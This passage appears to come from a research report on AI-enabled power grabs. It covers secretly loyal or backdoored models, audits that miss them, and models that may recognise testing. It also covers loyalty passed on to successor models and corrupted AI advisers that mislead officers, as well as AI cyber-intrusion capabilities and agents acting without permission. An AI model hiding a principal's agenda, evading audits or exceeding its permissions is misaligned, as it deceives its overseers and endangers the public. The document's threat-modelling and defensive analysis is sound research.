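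This definition excludes open loyalties, such as those of a robot that openly puts its commander above the law or a chatbot whose published rules favour its maker. Courts, customers and journalists can object to a bias they can see, and Kwon and colleagues think such pressure might be enough to deal with open loyalties. The definition also excludes systems that pick up a hidden goal by accident in training, which researchers call misalignment, because these systems have no principal. They may be just as dangerous, but investigators would have no one to trace the goal back to.

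Ordinary backdoors are harder to tell apart from secret loyalties. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes them by what the attacker decides in advance. An attacker who plants a backdoor chooses a trigger and a response, such as having a coding model write insecure code whenever a request mentions a certain year. To create a secret loyalty, the attacker instead chooses a goal, and the model works out how to serve it in situations the attacker never thought of. To do that, the model needs some representation of who its principal is, what the principal wants and how risky it would be to act.

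### How wide and how free

Kwon and colleagues treat the difference as a matter of degree along two axes, and Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes the ends of each. The first axis is how the loyalty becomes active, which ranges from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model assessing every situation for itself. The second is how the model acts, which ranges from taking one action the attacker specified to choosing actions by its own judgement.

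If an AI assistant in a defence ministry were secretly loyal to the chief executive of the company that built it, the assistant might behave in any of these ways.

| | Preset action | Action the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| **Active only on a signal** | When a file contains a certain phrase, it leaves one warning out of its summary | On reading the phrase, it starts to serve the executive in whatever way it judges best |
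| **Active all the time** | It describes the executive's company favourably in every summary | In every task it looks for a safe chance to help him, and usually does nothing |

The assistant that drops a warning has little more than a backdoor, and the one that always flatters the company shows something close to ordinary bias. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) consider systematic political bias the least worrying way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily.

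Secretly loyal AI systems that can choose their own actions matter most for a seizure of power, because nobody can plan in advance everything a system in a ministry should do during one. But a preset action might be enough for the systems in part of an army if the rest of the army did nothing.

The breadth of a secret loyalty affects how testers might detect it. If the loyalty is dormant until a signal activates it, testers are unlikely to find that signal. A loyalty that is always active gives testers more to find, because the system has to assess every situation, but the system may also recognize that it is being tested.

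### Grok 4 and Elon Musk

The closest thing to a public case came in July 2025. Musk's company xAI presented its new model, Grok 4, on 9 July, and within two days users had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requesting a one-word answer. It searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". For another user, it looked up Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, rather than whom Grok supported, it compared the arguments at length. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) reports that the model often consulted Musk's positions, for example when asked about colonizing Mars.

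The instructions Willison got Grok to reveal didn't mention Musk. On 15 July xAI explained that when Grok was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinion but that xAI had built it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then added an instruction to answer from independent analysis. Willison had guessed much the same cause and thought there was a good chance the behaviour was unintended.

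On that account, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty, because nobody had planned the behaviour and users could read the searches on their screens. Kwon and colleagues describe a deployed model, unnamed in their abstract, that "systematically" consulted one person's views. If they mean Grok 4, "systematically" is too strong for the mixed results Willison collected. The case does suggest that a model can come to favour its owner merely because it has information about who owns it. An executive who had planted a loyalty could offer the same explanation as xAI, and investigators would need the training records to check it.

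### Inserting a loyalty and hiding it

A secret loyalty would give its principal control of a state only if five steps all succeeded, so defenders need to block only one. Someone must insert the loyalty into a model, and the model must pass its tests. The loyalty must then reach later models, an army or government must come to depend on them, and they must act at a moment that suits the principal.

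One person can already insert crude hidden behaviour into a model. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator, acting alone, planted a backdoor in a DeepSeek model. Anyone who knew about the backdoor could use it to get round the model's safeguards, so it didn't make the model loyal to a particular person. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but might acquire them soon.

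That judgement may already be outdated. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) mentions AI agents that tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Those agents had agency, though they weren't working for a hidden principal.

Today, an insider would need accomplices to insert a sophisticated loyalty into an AI system. With automated AI research, he could do it alone, and few people would be watching. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of those, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read at most one in a million. The monitors look for harmful behaviour by agents, so they might not flag an agent that was carrying out an order from the chief executive.

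But he would still have to give the order, and a company record of instructions could expose him if he couldn't alter it or exempt himself from it. His AI researchers could also refuse. Davidson and colleagues want developers to make such refusals a rule and to adopt security that protects against senior executives.

The model then has to get through testing. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, researchers built small demonstration models with narrow secret loyalties, and tests that looked only at the models' behavior often missed the loyalty. This is evidence against a guess in Forethought's rough research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) that such tests could probably catch a secret loyalty at present. It is weaker evidence about a broad loyalty in a frontier system, which would have many more chances to reveal its loyalty but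 also more skill at hiding it.

Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of larger models, in which standard evaluations failed to distinguish production models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Automated research could make detection even harder if it left outside auditors with weaker AI than the company they are auditing has.

Auditors would have a better chance of detecting a secret loyalty if they could examine the model's internal workings and training data. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that even when a secretly loyal model does nothing, it has still considered whether to act, and this may leave traces inside it. Training a model to pursue a general goal also probably takes more data than training it to give one response, so there is more for a filter to catch. No one has shown that either method works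 against the kind of loyalty a coup would need.

### Reaching successors and institutions

A model that someone corrupts today will probably be obsolete before any army depends on AI, so the loyalty has to pass from each model to the next. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the direction of research and make the main decisions about training and release, even at Anthropic, where AI leads about a quarter of the research. But agents already write most of Anthropic's code, and AI companies use them to generate and filter training data, so a secretly loyal agent would have some access to its successor's development.

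If AI did all the research, the principal might not have to do anything else. Forethought thinks these attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a loyal system could then interfere with development until all the company's advanced models shared its loyalty. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies expect AI to take over the last human decisions in the research process between 2027 and 2028.

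This link may also be the easiest to guard. A loyal system could help its principal in too many small ways for anyone to monitor them all. But to make its successor loyal, it has to influence the successor's training, design or governing rules, or alter the model directly. The company can restrict access to these and monitor them closely.

Each generation also gives auditors another chance. Suppose they have a 20% chance of finding the loyalty in any one model. By the fifth generation, the chance that they have found it is

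1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

This assumes that the audits are independent. Repeating a test with the same blind spot doesn't make auditors more likely to detect a secret loyalty, and if a secretly loyal system runs the audits, they may have no chance of detecting it.

Secretly loyal AI systems must then be deployed in important institutions. Such institutions already use AI for advice. In a survey that Banerjee and Aarne cite, 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. Advisory systems can mislead officials, but they don't yet control armies.

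Davidson and colleagues warn that automated research could put one company so far ahead that it became both the main source of military AI and the only organization with the expertise to vet it. Strict testing at the time of purchase might come too late, because secretly loyal systems inside the company could already have worked hard to make the product pass. Buying from several suppliers would help if their models did not descend from the same earlier model. An army could also demand the development records of the earlier models that helped build its weapons, rather than inspect only the finished system.

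### The day itself

Davidson and colleagues end one of their scenarios with AI systems acting on their secret loyalty. In 2030, the fictional Dr Nathan Reeves runs a US government project that has centralized frontier AI development, and its systems are loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals can't countermand the order, and he declares himself head of state.

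Reeves needs everything to work the first time. He may not know whether the loyalty survived the latest round of training, and checking could leave evidence. If the loyalty needs a signal, the signal may not reach a closed military network. If the system chooses the moment itself, it may act too early and expose him. More capable AI would judge the moment better, but he would still be relying on a system that had deceived everyone else responsible for it.

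### What favours the defenders

Banerjee and Aarne list states, insiders, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents as the actors who might tamper with a model. Company leaders and states are the most able to do it. Company leaders may have authority over the training systems and the people who monitor them, and would be among the last employees replaced by AI. States can hack a company or recruit its staff, and would gain a great deal from tampering with a model that a rival government relied on. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence corrupts an American coding model, and the company that built it takes nine months to find out.

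Defenders can list plausible principals and test whether a model favours each of them, whereas they can't list every strange goal that might arise by accident. The tests would take a lot of work, because auditors would have to compare the model's behaviour across many situations. With 50 candidates and a 1% false-positive rate for each, auditors would also have about a 40% chance of accusing at least one innocent person or organization. The tests would miss a principal who wasn't on the list.

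Defenders can also practise by building models with secret loyalties and learning what the tampering looks like. If they catch a real case and trace it, they can dismiss or prosecute the person responsible, which makes a second attempt by that person much less likely. An accidental flaw has no culprit, so even after defenders find it, the next training run may produce it again.

Competition between AI companies also helps in defending against secret loyalties. Someone who has corrupted one company's model has probably not corrupted its rivals' models, so a government could have the models check each other's work. Misalignment, by contrast, might affect all of the models at once if every company used the same inadequate training methods.

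These advantages make a secret loyalty easier to defend against than misalignment, but it could still be hard to defend against if nobody knows how to prevent misalignment. They also help much more against an employee or a foreign spy than against a chief executive. A company hunting for a spy can use its best models and all its records. If the AI is secretly loyal to the chief executive, he may control the records, choose the auditors and decide how much computing power they get. Rivals' models can check his models only while they are about as capable.

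Forethought is less pessimistic about this than the Dr Reeves scenario might suggest. In a research note, it says companies will more likely than not keep tamper-proof records of all their training data by the time the danger is catastrophic, because AI will have made the engineering much faster. It suspects that frontier companies currently audit their models but can't reliably guarantee that the model in wide use is the one they audited. The defences would have to be in place before research is automated, and Forethought expects that companies won't have these training-data records if superhuman AI comes within a few years.

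Davidson and Pistillo both co-wrote Kwon and colleagues' paper, so its agreement with their other work adds little independent support for these assessments. The argument about the chief executive, however, doesn't depend on a forecast. Even a complete record of training offers no protection from him if he can alter it, so someone he can't dismiss has to hold a copy.

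## Strategic advice and the persuasion of gatekeepers

A plotter without robots or secretly loyal systems can still ask an AI system for advice. Davidson and colleagues expect that a leader with exclusive access to a large, skilled AI workforce would use it to form alliances, find legal loopholes and dismantle checks on his power while keeping plausible deniability. Such advice changes only the quality of his decisions. He still has to win over the generals, judges and party leaders, who remain in place.

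### What advice can supply

Suppose a president wants to postpone an election he expects to lose, and nine constitutional judges will rule on the postponement. An AI system that had processed all their judgments, speeches and interviews could estimate how each would vote and draft the argument most likely to sway the undecided ones. It could also identify party leaders who want something he can offer, and suggest a week when the opposition is busy with a leadership quarrel. Political staff already analyse a few dozen important people in this way, and cheap AI labour could extend the practice to every senior officer, judge and official in the country.

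Using AI in place of human advisers would also mean that fewer people know the plan. If each human adviser has an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the plan has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of staying secret with 20 advisers and an 81% chance with four. But the AI system may refuse to help, and its developer may keep records. Davidson and colleagues want developers to log and review how people use their systems, because some misuse becomes apparent only over many sessions.

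An adviser can't supply private information that nobody has recorded. The Moscow plotters of 1991 didn't know whether their troops would obey an order to attack, and the troops may not have known either. An adviser also can't make a president's promises believable, since a general will ask whether the president will still have a reason to keep them next year. The outcome also depends partly on luck, such as whether the leader escapes and finds a working phone.

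### How well AI predicts politics

A plotter's plan depends on predictions about other people, and researchers have measured forecasting better than any other part of strategy. They usually compare AI with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. In 2025 the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

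AI models had likely caught up with superforecasters by July 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which found the results more consistent with parity than with AI being better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024 and that the statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable every month. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable.

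Live contests avoid that problem. In September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin indistinguishable from chance and down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The four best individual forecasters were still human. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, although he works with an AI forecasting company.

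Tournament questions are often about politics, but forecasters use public information to predict events they can't influence. A plotter wants to know how his own choices would change events, such as what would happen if he dismissed the army chief in March rather than June. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions of this sort about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts consulted for the article thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters, but expected gradual improvement.

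One possible reason, which Davidson gave on AXRP, is that models learn persuasion from many conversations that show what persuades people, but rarely see a political plan together with its result. He therefore expected strategic planning to improve later than coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Forecasting start-ups partly get round this problem by giving their bots snapshots of old data and scoring them on events that have since happened, according to the Hindustan Times. That works less well for plans, because there is no record of what would have happened if a dismissal in March had been delayed until June.

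AI systems can try out different strategies in games and bargaining exercises. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private and then move simultaneously. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game. People plotting to seize power also need to choose and keep allies, but unlike Diplomacy players, they may not know what forces others have or whether their own will obey orders.

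In a 2025 competition run by MIT researchers, entrants wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Warm negotiators reached more deals, while dominant ones got more out of the deals they reached. Because both sides were AI systems, the results don't show how well an AI would negotiate with an experienced politician.

### What an advantage in skill is worth

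A simple model of contests separates the plotter's skill from the importance of skill. If his strategic skill is a and his opponents' is b, his chance of winning is

a^r / (a^r + b^r).

The exponent r measures how much skill affects the outcome. If r is 0, each side has an even chance, and if r is 1, a contestant's odds of winning equal the ratio of his skill to his opponents'. Suppose better advice makes him ten times as skilled as his opponents and r is 0.5. His odds are then the square root of 10, or about 3.16 to 1, which gives him a 76% chance of winning.

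| Plotter's skill compared with opponents' | r = 1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times | 91% | 76% | 64% |
| Twice | 67% | 59% | 54% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If r is 0.25, he would need a 10,000-fold advantage to get the 91% chance of winning that a tenfold advantage gives him when r is 1. Nobody has measured r for seizures of power. It is probably low for a coup that accidents can decide in one night. Executive aggrandizement takes years and involves many decisions, so skill has more chances to matter. A leader who has to win five such contests in a row has a 3% chance of winning them all if his chance in each is 50%, and a 25% chance if it is 76%. A leader who loses may also get another chance. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, went to prison and won the presidency in 1998.

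The table assumes that the two sides would have even chances if they were equally skilled. If a group of colonels starts with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, a tenfold advantage at r = 0.5 raises it to 26%. A president who starts at 50% reaches 76% with the same advice. Better advice therefore adds more percentage points to the chances of someone who already holds office, though it multiplies the colonels' chances by more.

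Using more AI copies doesn't necessarily add skill, either. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, while a team of the best ten almost matched them. A plotter with a million AI advisers would still have to work out which advice to follow.

If a would-be ruler's opponents get equally good advice, he has no advantage in skill, and the outcome depends on troops, money, votes and luck. This is close to happening in forecasting, where an opposition party can use ordinary commercial models as easily as a president can. According to Astral Codex Ten, these models are only about six months behind specialized forecasting systems, and anyone can ask them questions that would have taken a team of superforecasters weeks and thousands of dollars to answer.

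Two sides with equally good advice can still differ in their power to act on it. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that if a president's AI systems already run an agency, his opponents' systems can analyse its decisions and recommend others but have no legal authority to make them.

### Buying support that lasts

A plotter can win over gatekeepers by paying them, which political scientists call co-optation. The best-known account of what this costs is selectorate theory. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors, sets out the theory. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who rules, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. A ruler who needs only a small coalition can buy its loyalty with private rewards such as money and posts. In a large coalition, each member's share of those rewards would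 be too small, so the ruler does better to provide things that benefit everyone, such as roads and schools.

Suppose a ruler needs 50 supporters from a selectorate of 5,000 and can pay each of them $2 million a year. A rival offers one of the 50 the same sum to change sides. Once in power, however, the rival can choose any 50 people he likes. If he chose at random, the defector would have a 1% chance of being included. The ruler's promise is easier to believe because he has paid before and still needs these 50 people, who can withdraw their support if he breaks his word.

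AI weakens that promise by reducing the number of people he needs. Davidson and colleagues warn that a coup leader could eventually replace all his human supporters, including his closest allies, with loyal AI systems. Say one of the 50 expects $2 million a year for ten years, or $20 million in all. If the ruler automates their jobs after the first year and keeps only five of them at the old rate, each supporter can expect

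$2 million + 0.1 × $18 million = $3.8 million.

That is less than a fifth of what the ruler seemed to be offering. It also leaves out the chance that he will imprison the other 45 because they know too much.

Gatekeepers who see this coming should refuse, or demand something the ruler can't take back. For example, they might insist that his military AI systems accept an order only if several gatekeepers approve it. They could then believe his promise again, because they could still stop him, but he would no longer have sole control. A better adviser can't remove this conflict between keeping allies and doing without them.

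There is some historical reason to doubt that fear of being discarded will deter people from helping someone seize power. In 1934 Hitler ordered the killing of Ernst Röhm and other leaders of the SA, the party militia that had helped him to power. Allies of ambitious men have often known of such cases and joined them anyway. A general who expects his colleagues to join a coup faces immediate punishment if he refuses, whereas his replacement by a robot might be five years away. His fear of replacement would do more to protect the state if he and his colleagues discussed it before anyone asked them to take part.

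### AI against expert persuaders

A plotter who can't bribe gatekeepers may try to persuade them. Early AI systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and a debating system described in 2021 couldn't match professional debaters (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). Results improved quickly with newer language models. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about a fifth, and that the effect lasted at least two months. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), another study led by Hackenburg, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with information, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them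 less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues then compared AI with experts in four experiments totalling 18,978 conversations. In the political experiments, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000.

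The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the AI, studied their old conversations and looked at what it would have written in their place. Their results improved by one point, which could have been chance, and the AI stayed about four points ahead.

AI also did better than professional canvassers when real money was involved. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children asked people to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

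The advantage seems to come from volume. AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human message length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly couldn't tell them apart.

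When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This fading seriously limits a leader who needs lasting public support, but it matters less to someone who only needs to persuade a commander to stay in barracks for one night.

### Generals and judges

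Unlike a survey participant, a general deciding whether to join a coup could die if he chooses wrongly. The Ghanaian officers Singh interviewed mostly backed whoever looked likely to win, so arguments about the merits of the government may matter less to a general than news of what other officers are doing. He can check that news and has good reason to do so.

The general would also probably hear the offer in a private conversation, where nobody can deliver 300 words in a second. The experiments covered only text, but AI tied with the debaters at human speed, which suggests that much of its advantage would disappear in conversation. A plotter could rehearse with an AI beforehand, though AI coaching helped the debaters only a little. It may help him more that the general has known him for twenty years. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers and note that AI's advantage may not hold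 against persuaders whom people already know and trust.

Judges read long written arguments, so volume might help more with them. But a judge usually hears from both sides, and the other side can use AI too. A judge also knows far more about the law than most participants knew about their policy issue. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed participants and 5.4 among better informed ones, so knowledge protected participants only a little. It is unknown whether a judge's training would offer more protection.

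A small effect could still decide a close case, since a president who is losing five to four needs to change only one judge's mind. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders. But those people had nothing to lose by changing their minds, unlike a judge facing a constitutional crisis.

Hackenburg and colleagues raise another possibility, which is that the companies that build the models can decide which positions the models will argue for. A supplier could then give one side an advantage even if every party has access to the same AI.

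### One adviser for the whole army

The supplier's influence would be greatest if officers relied on a single AI system for strategic advice. Plotters who controlled that system could use it to tell every officer at once that the coup had the army's support. They could gain control by hacking the system or, as Davidson and colleagues add, through its secret loyalty to them.

In the earlier example, each of ten commanders joins a coup only if he expects at least five of the other nine to join. Suppose each has an independent 80% chance of believing the adviser and joining. For any one commander, the chance that at least five of the others will join is then 98%. He should therefore join even if he is certain that the adviser's message is false. His own good judgement doesn't protect him from the lie, because his decision depends on what he expects his colleagues to do.

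Suppose half the army uses a second adviser that the plotters don't control. If only users of the corrupted adviser can be fooled, each commander's average chance of joining falls to 40%, and the chance that at least five of the nine join falls to 27%. A commander who doubts the message should then stay out. The second adviser can be less capable than the first, as long as it is independent of the plotters and officers know that many of their colleagues use it.

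The calculation treats the commanders' beliefs as independent, but commanders who share a headquarters will talk to each other and may all believe the message or all reject it. Talking can help them find out the truth unless the plotters also control their communications. An adviser that normally discusses fuel and maps would arouse suspicion if it suddenly announced who was running the country.

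Armies could prepare for this by telling officers in advance that no AI adviser has the authority to report which side other units are on, and by requiring commanders to confirm any such claim with one another directly. The plotters hope that each officer will do what he expects his colleagues to do. If everyone knows the rule, each officer can expect the others to ignore the message, which gives him a reason to ignore it too.

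Such a rule would be less useful against an adviser that made no claims about the coup and only recommended waiting for clear orders. That advice sounds prudent, and each officer might follow it without noticing that all the others had received it too. This could be enough for the coup to succeed, because the plotters need most of the army to do nothing. To find such a bias before a crisis, auditors would have to test what the adviser tells a commander to do during an illegal seizure of power, which ordinary tests of military advice might never include.

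## Cyber operations during a seizure of power

During a coup, hackers could change what officers believe, for example by corrupting the army's AI adviser. They could also cut the communications that loyal forces need, or take over machines that would otherwise fight the plotters. All of these attacks begin with breaking into computer systems, which AI has become much better at, but the steps that follow differ greatly from one attack to another.

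### What an attack has to achieve

Plotters have to keep loyal forces and the public from acting together until the plotters hold the capital. A few hours may be enough, but a cyberattack has to isolate nearly everyone who could intervene. Suppose any one of five loyal units could defeat the coup, and the attack has an 80% chance of cutting off each. If the chances are independent, it cuts off all five only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If the units all rely on one network, the figure could approach 80%.

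A communications blackout leaves officers without news, and most would probably stay in barracks. This helps plotters who already have enough troops near the leader, but not those who need other commanders to join them. The three plotters in the earlier example falsely claimed on the radio to hold five garrisons, and in a total blackout nobody would have heard the claim.

Plotters who want to shape what people believe need working communication channels, and they need to keep the leader from having any. A false announcement has to reach many people at once and stay credible until they have committed themselves. In March 2022, hackers made a Ukrainian television channel display a false message that President Volodymyr Zelensky had told his country to surrender, while a faked video of him circulated online. Zelensky posted a video denying it the same day, and his soldiers kept fighting.

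Taking control of automated forces is harder than disabling them. Hackers can disable a robot in a moment, but to hold a parliament building with robots, they would have to keep issuing commands the robots accept, perhaps for days, while the rightful operators try to regain control. A group that only disables the robots still needs its own force to hold the building.

### Turkey, July 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, rebel soldiers blocked the Bosphorus bridges in Istanbul and jets flew low over Ankara. Shortly after midnight, a presenter on the state broadcaster read the rebels' statement that the armed forces had taken over. Within about half an hour, President Erdoğan, who had been on holiday, appeared by video call on the private channel CNN Türk and asked people to go into the streets. The commander of the First Army told television viewers that only a small group was behind the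 coup. Imams called people out over mosque loudspeakers. Rebel soldiers reached CNN Türk's studio about three hours after Erdoğan's call.

The rebels had captured one broadcaster but left the mobile networks, the internet and the private channels running. Their officers were coordinating through a WhatsApp group, so shutting down mobile data across the country might have silenced Erdoğan but also cut the rebels off from their own units.

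Turkey's failed 2016 coup is good evidence that a leader who can still speak can undo the rebels' broadcast, but much weaker evidence that silencing him would have been enough for the coup to succeed. A more selective attack could have kept President Erdoğan off the air while the rebels' statement was still credible. Officers might then have concluded that he was dead or captured, which might have changed the result. But the First Army's commander opposed the coup for reasons that didn't depend on Erdoğan's televised phone call, and the mosques had their own loudspeakers. The rebels had also started hours early because they feared that the intelligence service had discovered their plan.

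### How well AI breaks into test networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One range imitates a company's network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates it would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average.

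A newer version finished 6 of 10 runs in May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few runs, the improvement could be luck, since two equally good versions would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour almost one time in five. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 runs on a simulated industrial control system that no model had completed before, which is stronger evidence of progress. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that they got further with larger computing budgets, with no sign of the gains levelling off.

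AISI also estimates how long a cyber task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means growth of nearly sixfold a year instead of nearly threefold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI doesn't know whether they mark a new, faster trend, partly because it has only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

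Those ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

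Zero Energy does not fully replicate a real network. It had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, cautioned that the test was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organizations' networks on their own.

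Fifteen hours is longer than the Turkish rebels had before their coup collapsed. Plotters would therefore have to break in beforehand and stay hidden until the coup began, and if defenders noticed them, the whole plot might be exposed. Avoiding detection matters more here than speed, but AI models have improved less at it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tests of evasion, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%.

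OpenAI gave Astra a "Critical" cyber rating on 1 September 2026. A model earns this rating if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. As evidence, OpenAI described how Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets or on its most difficult challenges, though it and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". Neither describes a test on a military command network.

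Some of the evidence from 2026 comes from outside simulations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that AI agents in several organizations' evaluations acted against real systems or people without permission.

### What cyber attacks have done in war

Ukraine has suffered some of the most serious cyber attacks by one state on another. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. Engineers restored it within six hours, largely by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. About an hour before the Russian invasion of February 2022, an attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The Ukrainian army relied on that satellite network, but it had other means of communication and held Kyiv. The day after the invasion began, amid rumours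 that he had fled, Zelensky filmed himself with his senior officials in a street in the capital.

In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov measured such effects more systematically by comparing the timing of cyber attacks and violence in the war in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2016. They found that the cyber attacks had little or no influence on the fighting. Both sides struggled to coordinate cyber attacks with the violence.

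A coup is shorter than a war, though, and an outage that hardly matters over a two-year campaign could last through the night on which a coup is decided. In December 2023, an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, disrupted service for some 24 million subscribers for days, so hackers can already cause a blackout long enough for a coup. But the attack took a long time to prepare. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company's systems since at least May, and a conspiracy of army officers might not stay secret for seven months.

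These attackers were states, or groups working for states, and they had years of practice. AI could give much smaller groups similar skill, which is what worries people about Mythos.

### How many people a plot still needs

*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a 2026 forum post, describes how such a small coalition could use disruption to take power. First, the group gets early or privileged access to AI with strong cyber skills. It then looks for weaknesses in politically important infrastructure and waits for a contested election, a succession or another crisis to attack. The disruption weakens public trust and makes it harder for institutions to coordinate. While defenders struggle to respond, the group uses its political, bureaucratic or security connections to claim authority.

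The post says Mythos makes the access, the search and the timing more plausible, but it doesn't say the same of the last step, getting officials and commanders to accept the group's claim to power. Disrupting a state therefore takes far fewer people than ruling one. Suppose a plot needs 10 hackers and 40 officers, and each has an independent 2% chance of giving it away. The plot stays secret 36% of the time. If AI replaces all the hackers, the figure rises to 45%, but the plotters still have to recruit the 40 officers.

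One commenter on the post applied Singh's theory of coups and compared a hacking model that only one company has to a radio station in Libya in 1969, when Muammar Gaddafi took power. But a radio station gives every officer the same news at the same moment, while a hacking model can at most help a plotter capture a channel that does this. Another commenter, who claims experience as a hacker, objected that motivated people in their twenties can already break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that the break-in is rarely the decisive act.

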